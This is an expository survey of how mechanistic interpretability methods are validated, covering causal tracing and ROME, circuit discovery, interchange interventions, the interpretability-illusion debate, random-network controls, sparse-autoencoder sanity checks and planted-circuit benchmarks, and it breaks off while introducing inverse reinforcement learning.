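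Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak. The layers may do something together that none does alone, in which case the result applies to the group rather than to the middle layer in particular.

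The choice of measure also affects which heads are detected. After a swap of names, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so restoring a head that reduces this probability could not lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two negative name movers went undetected for this reason, although the logit difference revealed both. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference but warn that it can rise when a patch merely damages the model, because the damage lowers the logit of the wrong answer that the corrupted prompt makes more likely.

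Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing facts in the places they had found. Their editing method, ROME, treats a table of weights W in a block of neurons as a memory that returns a value v for a key k. The key represents the subject. To insert a new fact, ROME adds a small correction Δ so that

(W + Δ)k ≈ v

where v is a value that makes the model give the new answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of making a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". The edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they knew where the facts were stored, and how.

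In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the location that tracing identifies barely predicts where editing works. They also explain that a successful edit is weak confirmation of that location, since it does not show that the edit worked because of the location, that the change had to be made there, or that another layer would have been worse.

This result could mean that causal tracing does not find where facts are stored. If it did, editing the weights at that location should change the fact more effectively than editing weights elsewhere.

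The other reading is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing identifies activations that can bring back the right answer while the weights stay fixed, whereas editing identifies weights that can be changed to produce a new answer, even if the old fact is left intact. An edit in one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes because every layer adds to the same running list of numbers. On this reading, tracing may correctly show how information moves through the model.

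The second reading seems more plausible, but it supports less than Meng and colleagues claimed. They said that facts were stored in the blocks that tracing picked out, and used editing as evidence. If editing can succeed in blocks where the fact isn't stored, it can't support that claim.

### Different circuits for the same task

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated much of the work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method starts at the output and replaces the activation on each incoming connection with the one from a corrupted prompt. If the output hardly changes, the method discards the connection. It then repeats the process for the components that feed into the remaining connections. The result can depend on small differences between inputs, because discarding one connection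 affects how much the next one appears to matter.

Makou and colleagues used this method to test whether models have different circuits for rare and common words. In their copying task, the model had to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They divided words into four bands by how often they appear in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran the search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

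The circuits differed between bands. In the largest model, two circuits shared on average 37% of their combined connections if they came from different bands and 39% if they came from the same band, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. Only 21% to 27% of the connections in a single circuit from that model appeared in all three searches on the same band. Despite this, circuits from one search were about as accurate on the test data from another search as on their own.

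Makou and colleagues tested whether the connections found for only one band helped that band more than the others by adding them to the connections that all five conditions shared. The added connections improved performance on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

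The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of connections in the circuits for rarer words. The difference did not appear in a second task, in which the model had to match a verb to its subject.

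They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. Using the same procedure on these transformers, they found circuits that differed in function as well as in their connections.

How strictly researchers test a circuit also affects how good it looks. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search discarded. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit comes from this more lenient kind of test, because Wang and colleagues kept or removed whole heads at each position and never tested the circuit's connections alone.

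## Testing a proposed algorithm, and why several can pass the same test

Patching identifies activations that affect an answer, but several operations could explain the same effect. To narrow them down, a researcher can write out an algorithm the network might follow and use it to predict how each patch should change the output.

### Swapping values between two inputs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. It might add x and y first, store the result, and then add z. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain how to test such a hypothesis. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a short program with a variable S for x + y, and picks the network activations that might hold S.

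For the input (1, 2, 3), the program returns 6. For a second input, (4, 5, 6), S is 4 + 5 = 9. If the researcher runs the program on the first input but sets S to 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the first input, but replaces the chosen activations with those from the second. If those activations hold S, the network should also output 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an exact prediction of the output.

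The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the program and the network agree:

IIA = (1/n²) Σ [ network's output on b with activations from s = program's output on b with S from s ]

Here b and s each run over all n inputs, and the bracket is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that at 100% the program is an exact abstraction of the network, and a lower score measures how closely it approximates one. On a task with two possible answers, guessing gives about 50%.

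Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". Their program worked out how matching phrases in the two sentences relate and combined the results. They swapped activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. BERT matched the program on only some swaps, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap matched. For most phrases they found sizeable sets in BERT, and much smaller ones in a network that did the task badly. Probing classifiers could read the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location they tried, but swaps worked in only a few.

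### Learning where the variables are

A variable may be spread over several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ holds x₁. They run the network on (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60. With the matching swap, the program has two 1s and answers yes, but the network's total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers no. If the researcher first rotates the hidden units back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly x₁. Replacing that coordinate with its value from (1, 1) and rotating forward again gives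 a total of 1.88, so the network answers yes.

In a larger network, the right rotation isn't known in advance, so distributed alignment search finds one by gradient descent. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both lists of activations, copies the values in the dimensions assigned to the variable from one list to the other, and rotates the result back. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's output matches the program's more often. The researcher has to choose how many dimensions each variable gets, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number too.

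Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that takes two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects are equal within both pairs or within neither. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no for (A, B, C, C). The obvious program checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, this program had an IIA of 100% with the learned rotation, but only 60% with a search over groups of whole neurons. Another program, which stores the first object, stayed at about 50%. These scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the same input pairs used to learn the rotation.

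In a second experiment, a wrong description got a perfect score. BERT judged pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found 256 dimensions that scored 100% when tested as a variable for whether one word entails the other. But the researchers could also split those dimensions into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT was apparently storing the two words there and had not yet computed how they relate. The first test could not reveal this, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. The same kind of split failed in the network that compares pairs, which suggests that this network does compute whether two objects are equal.

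### An illusion with three hidden units

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a learned direction can pass the test even though the network does not use it. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is zero for every input. The third carries x to the output.

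To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces only the part of the activations that lies along v:

h_patched = h + [(h_source − h) · v] v

The vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the disconnected and dormant units equally. Suppose we patch along v from x = 5 into x = 1. The part of (1, 0, 1) along v is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the part of (5, 0, 5) along v is (2.5, 2.5, 0). Replacing the first part with the second in (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).

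| What the researcher copies from x = 5 into x = 1 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction scores as well as the third unit, although copying either of its two units alone has no effect. Copying along the direction changes both units together, so the first unit's difference between the inputs moves the second unit away from zero. Ablation does not reveal the problem either. Setting the activation along (1, 1, 0) to zero turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, as it would if the direction carried x.

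Language models have many disconnected dimensions. Each block of neurons in GPT-2 small has 3,072 activations but adds only 768 numbers to the model's running list, so at least 2,304 dimensions of those activations are disconnected.

### The illusion in language models

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for which name comes first, then patched along it between prompts with the names in opposite orders. They did this in a block of neurons that the original study of the circuit had found to contribute little, and in the running list just after that block. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

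| Location | Patching everything there | Patching the learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of neurons | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Running list | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the block, the learned direction had a large effect, but most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part. Patching the whole block slightly helped the model. In the running list, removing the part of the direction that the name mover heads do not read made little difference, and the direction closely matched the one to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the block after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the effect does not depend on anything the block has learned.

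The researchers found the same pattern for facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" could change the answer from Paris to Rome, but the effect vanished without the disconnected part. This also helps explain why editing a fact can succeed in a layer that does not store it. In layers 20 to 35, changing activations along one direction could closely imitate edits made with ROME, but these changes also had almost no effect without their disconnected part. An edit may work by activating a dormant route to the new answer.

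### The reply

Some of the researchers behind distributed alignment search reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) apply the same check to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the real carrier of x. The part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this check the third unit seems to be an illusion too.

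This example is weaker than it looks because the loss comes from using a shorter vector, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling the vector to increase the loss, but it removes the loss, giving hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. However, (1, 1, 0) then passes too, which is a problem for Makelov and colleagues. The toy network's output depends on the hidden units along only one direction, so the check cannot separate good directions from bad ones there. It can in a language model, where a block writes 768 numbers.

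The reply's argument about rotation is harder to dismiss. If (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) replace the first two hidden units as axes, the same network computes

x − x + x

The network now has two routes that each carry x and a third that cancels one of them. There is no mathematical reason to prefer the original axes, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their toy network. They answer that in a language model, a rotation that made the illusory direction look natural would have to mix activations from different components. They also find it implausible that every block of neurons between two communicating heads contains strong signals that happen to cancel.

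Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a result. The direction in the block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues got about the same figure for the block, compared with 70% for the running list. They conclude that the method correctly found nothing in the block. They point out that if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name falls by about half, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that three components with an effect of that size would together change the answer. Both groups think the block does little for this task. For the facts, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of prompts and never tested on others, so it may represent nothing more general than "give the other prompt's answer".

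Wu and colleagues hold that a good explanation predicts what the network will do under a stated set of interventions, and that a network may have several good explanations. Makelov and colleagues also require an explanation to describe the route that information takes when nobody intervenes. They admit that they have no agreed definition of a true explanation. Requiring patched activations to look natural would not be enough, since patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published in 2024.

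### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the same test in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

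They first tested every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way consistent with the activations to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found 45,543 readings in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted, and 159 mappings had an IIA of 100% even after the researchers discarded redundant ones.

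Some of the readings differ very little, so the total of 45,543 exaggerates their variety. In another of the XOR networks, one neuron signals that the inputs are not both 1, and another signals that neither input is 1. A neuron in the next layer can be read as computing "the first or the second signal is on" or "the first signal is on". These are equivalent because the second signal is never on without the first. Other readings differ more, because the researcher can put the boundary between "off" and "on" at different places in a neuron's range. The finding that two separate algorithms both fit does not depend on the total.

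As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The larger figures for circuits are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

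Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks of a fixed size to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four, and then did not change significantly. A network with more to compute probably has fewer spare neurons that could support an alternative explanation.

Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and it would be a doubtful guide even if it had left only one. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different account of a network because it needs one more neuron. Gradient descent reduces error, and a network with spare neurons can reach low error in a roundabout way, so the simplest explanation may not be the correct one.

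It is unclear how far these counts apply to language models, which are much larger than the XOR networks but also learn many more tasks. The XOR test is also very easy to pass, because two binary inputs have only four combinations, which gives 16 possible swaps, each with a yes-or-no result. A swap test on a language model can use thousands of sentences and many possible answers, which should rule out more rivals. Méloux and colleagues also tested one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone that each reproduced those layers' output.

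### Mappings without restrictions

A swap test also depends on which mappings the researcher allows. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which assume that each variable lies along straight directions in activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof needs four further assumptions:

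- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, it can set the activations to whatever values make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The mapping then contains the algorithm, and the network only needs to preserve information about its input and respond to changes in its activations.

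This can also happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the task about Mary and John. The algorithm's only variable records whether the repeated name came first or second. With flexible mappings, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Hewitt and Liang had raised the same concern about classifiers powerful enough to learn a task by themselves.

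Claims about which layer holds a variable also depend on the mapping. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations worked well in the first layer and poorly in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. Flexible mappings worked almost perfectly in every layer. The low score in the third layer therefore shows only that a rotation cannot isolate the variable there, not that the variable is absent.

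Testing a mapping on new material can still catch some spurious successes. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Scores for rotations also followed the model's own ability during training much more closely than the flexible mapping's scores did. That is some reason to trust rotations more, although the researchers could not justify the preference formally, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself. They advise restricting the mapping to linear functions when there is reason to believe that the network represents the relevant features linearly. There is such evidence for Othello-GPT's board, but nobody has checked most variables in a language model as thoroughly.

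### Whether it matters which explanation is true

One response is to stop asking for a single true explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. On this view, a direction that reliably changes a model's answer is useful whether or not the model normally uses it.

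That is reasonable for someone who only wants to change answers in ways they have already tested, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know how the model will behave elsewhere. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, whereas two algorithms that pass the same swap test are known to agree only on the swaps that someone tried. The choice can also matter for repairs. If an engineer removes the first hidden unit from the toy network because (1, 1, 0) seemed to carry x, the output does not change.

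The demand for a unique mechanism is too strong, though, if it means ruling out every conceivable rival. If two explanations differ only in situations that cannot arise, choosing the wrong one will never lead to a wrong prediction. For a claim about a causal role, it is more important to rule out rivals that make different predictions in cases people care about, and researchers can often do this by choosing better swaps. In the addition example, suppose the chosen activations actually held y + z. Copying them from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) would give 1 + 11 = 12, which the x + y hypothesis also predicts. Copying from (4, 5, 7) instead would distinguish the two hypotheses, because x + y still predicts 12 but y + z predicts 13.

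## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are already known

A swap test can rule out a rival explanation only if somebody has thought of that explanation. Researchers can learn about a method's errors more directly by running it on systems they already understand. The method needs to find a known mechanism in systems that contain it, and find nothing in systems that contain nothing relevant. If a procedure reports a unit for French in 95% of the networks that have one, but also in 95% of networks with random weights, its report gives no reason to believe the unit exists.

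### A microprocessor running three games

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate each transistor while the chip runs a game. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a behaviour.

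Engineers know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a unit that adds the numbers in two small stores called registers. That unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. A useful method should bring a researcher closer to this description.

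Jonas and Kording began with the equivalent of ablation. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong when forced on belongs to something like an adder, which any program can use. The instructions that make up Donkey Kong are in memory, outside the chip, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" is misleading. Suppose the transistor helps to carry out an instruction that Donkey Kong uses at start-up and the other two games do not. Forcing it on stops only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop any fourth game that used the same instruction. A transistor with no effect in this test may still matter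 once the game is under way.

To make tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron firing, and plotted how often these switches happened against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting it, and they suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.

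The other analyses gave a mixture of true, false and unhelpful results.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, and the groups partly reflect its different uses |
| Correlating pairs of transistors | Most pairs look almost independent | The chip coordinates its transistors closely |
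| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | The influence runs both ways |
| Summarising all activity with six signals | Some signals match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both matches are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

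Someone who did not already understand the chip could not have told from these results which ones to believe.

### Whether a chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are noisier, more redundant and far more parallel than the chip, that they can reorganise after damage, and that they evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. They argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. This argument is incomplete, because a method can depend on a property that brains have and chips lack. For example, if neurons with related functions sit together in the brain, averaging over a region may be more informative there than in a chip.

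Like the chip and unlike a brain, a trained network usually gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, and researchers can record or change any part of it. But the chip keeps its program separately in memory, while a network's weights are both its machinery and its program. Nobody could have designed a transistor for Donkey Kong, since the chip dates from 1975 and the game from 1981. Training a network on French text, by contrast, could produce a component that matters only for French. A component that seems specific to one task may therefore really be so in a network, but ablation on a handful of tasks cannot rule out that it matters for others.

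Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the processor was executing. Network researchers can come close to that control by using two prompts that differ in one word. The chip study tried nothing like activation patching, so it is weaker evidence against patching than against ablation or tuning curves.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

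In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a type of analysis common at the time, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into many small cubes, and the researchers tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests would give about 500 false alarms.

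*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT. The researchers gave the model random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for patterns in each layer that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, although the model had learned nothing about language.

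According to the paper, the correlations should disappear after correcting for the number of tests. The classifier succeeds for a different reason. As in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, the classifier itself learned to use traces of words like "awful" that survive the random layers. The information is present in the network, but the network did not compute it.

The paper separates four kinds of error:

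- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample or the random starting point, or the researcher has not corrected for making many tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when someone looks for a single French neuron in a network that spreads the information over hundreds.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as they did in the XOR networks.
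- **Measuring something other than what is claimed:** a researcher shows that a classifier can read sentiment from the activations, and reports that the network computes sentiment.

The experiment on BERT combines estimation error with a mismatch between measurement and claim. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because more data of the same kind does not remove it. In its example network, A and B each copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A circuit that keeps only A and sets B to zero gives the right output for every input, and so does one that keeps only B. The two circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest does not decide between them.

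Interventions can distinguish these circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components matches all these results. In a large network, however, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the rival circuits.

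### Testing against randomised networks

To guard against dead salmons, the paper proposes running the same method on many copies of the network with randomised weights. If there are B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

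*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three trials of this test, each with 100 randomised copies. In the first, classifiers predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of a trained BERT. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than on the randomised copies. Their advantage over the copies grew in later layers, so a larger sample might have given a different result. In the second trial, on parts of speech, they did significantly better than on the copies only in the middle layers.

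The third trial used place names. A linear function of the language model Pythia-160M's input word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. When the researchers kept those vectors but randomised the layers above them, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the input vectors, and by the last layer they did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained layers add some geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

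The choice of random network determines what the comparison can show. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add. Researchers can also compare the network with copies saved partway through training. The paper calls its test a low bar. The test would catch the flexible mappings that scored 100% on random language models, but it could not distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network perfectly.

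### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model before any training
- a version with every table of weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
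- a version randomised in the same way except for the tables that turn words into vectors and vectors back into words

They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version had a clearer advantage in the smaller models. On the meaningless input, the scores were close to chance.

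Many features in the random networks were active on only one word or a few, which makes them easy to label. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve structure already present in the input. If the activations are a sum of a few word features, h = Dz, then multiplying them by a random table of weights W gives

Wh = (WD)z

which is a sum of the same features z along new directions. An autoencoder may be able to recover them even though the network has done nothing useful with them.

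To measure how closely features were tied to particular words, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word t. A feature active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but the features of the random ones did not become more complex in this way. High entropy alone does not make a feature abstract, however, since it was also high on the meaningless input, where the autoencoder had no consistent word vectors to find.

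Heap and colleagues show that a high average score for labels is not evidence of learned computation. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a response to the original result, based on Pythia-1B. Autoencoders for the trained model did better than those for the random one on most measures, particularly when researchers used a few features to identify a text's language or a person's profession, for example. They scored only slightly higher on labels, which supports the original result. Some of the other differences come from the networks themselves, since classifiers that read the activations without an autoencoder were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

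Another useful check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features from a random GPT-2 could also get high scores for their labels, but those features did not reappear after retraining.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature direction had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing the language its people speak, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

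This restriction still left the autoencoders plenty of room to learn, because a direction can satisfy it and have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so the editing test does detect some of what training adds. But the best single feature could still identify a concept as accurately as in an ordinary autoencoder (0.70 in both cases, where guessing gives 0.50). With 73,728 features to choose from, one of them is likely to match a given concept by chance.

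### Planted features

Tests on random networks show whether a method finds things that are not there. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover known features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with each activation combining about 20 features. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct number of features to learn and the correct number to use at a time.

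When all the features were equally common, TopK autoencoders, which use a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types recovered almost none, although they reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic test, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, mainly by learning the most common features. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

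A good result on a planted test may depend on how the artificial features were made. Changing only how often they occurred cut the share recovered from 99.9% to 43%. They also occurred independently of one another and lay along straight directions, and real features may have neither property.

### Planted circuits

Researchers can plant a whole algorithm as well. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows which components carry out each step. The resulting networks are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of networks trained by gradient descent to follow known programs. During training, researchers swapped activations between inputs and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the program's. They also penalised any influence from components outside the planned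 circuit.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), used this approach to train a network with a known circuit for the task about Mary and John. Each method being tested scores every connection by importance. The benchmark then measures how often a connection in the known circuit scores higher than one outside it. A perfect method would get 1, and random scores would get 0.5.

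They also compared methods on four ordinary language models, with tasks that include arithmetic and school science questions. Nobody knows the full circuits there, so the researchers measured how much of the model's behaviour a proposed circuit C preserves:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. They measured f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and calculated two areas from the resulting curve. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find components which help with the task. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits' performance differs from the full network's, so it is also larger for methods that miss components which hurt performance, such as the negative name movers.

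The methods that did best at finding circuits either estimate the effect of each patch from gradients, instead of running every patch separately, or learn by gradient descent which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search did best at locating the variables of a proposed algorithm, while sparse-autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further improvements from a later competition on the same benchmark. Combining several methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable helped with finding circuits, and methods that used non-linear functions improved substantially at locating variables.

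We do not yet know whether methods that succeed on planted circuits will also succeed on networks trained in the ordinary way. Those rankings on ordinary models cannot settle this, because a high value of f shows only that a circuit reproduces the behaviour, and several different circuits might do that. The planted circuit is known, but the training that put it there also discouraged the backups and overlapping routes that make GPT-2 hard to analyse, so a method that finds it may still fail in GPT-2. Failure on a planted circuit is more informative, because a method that misses a circuit in an easier network is unlikely to be reliable in a harder one.

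Gains from non-linear methods should be interpreted with particular caution because flexible mappings did so well on random language models. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark offers some protection because it has a private test set, which for the task about Mary and John uses names absent from the public data. Running the winning methods on randomised copies of the same models would be a more direct check.

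## Inferring a goal from an agent's choices

A claim about an agent's goal is harder to check than a claim about a planted circuit, because researchers chose the program the circuit follows. Engineers choose what to reward in training, but an agent may earn that reward while pursuing something else that happens to coincide with it. An observer sees only the agent's choices, which depend on both its goal and how it pursues that goal.

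### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer what people value from what they do. They usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption.

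They describe an agent by two things. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes all the agent's skill and all its biases, turns R into a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation:

p(R) = π

Only π shows in behaviour. Suppose an agent at a junction can go left or right, and always goes right. Each of these pairs explains what it does:

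| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the action with the higher reward | 0 | 1 |
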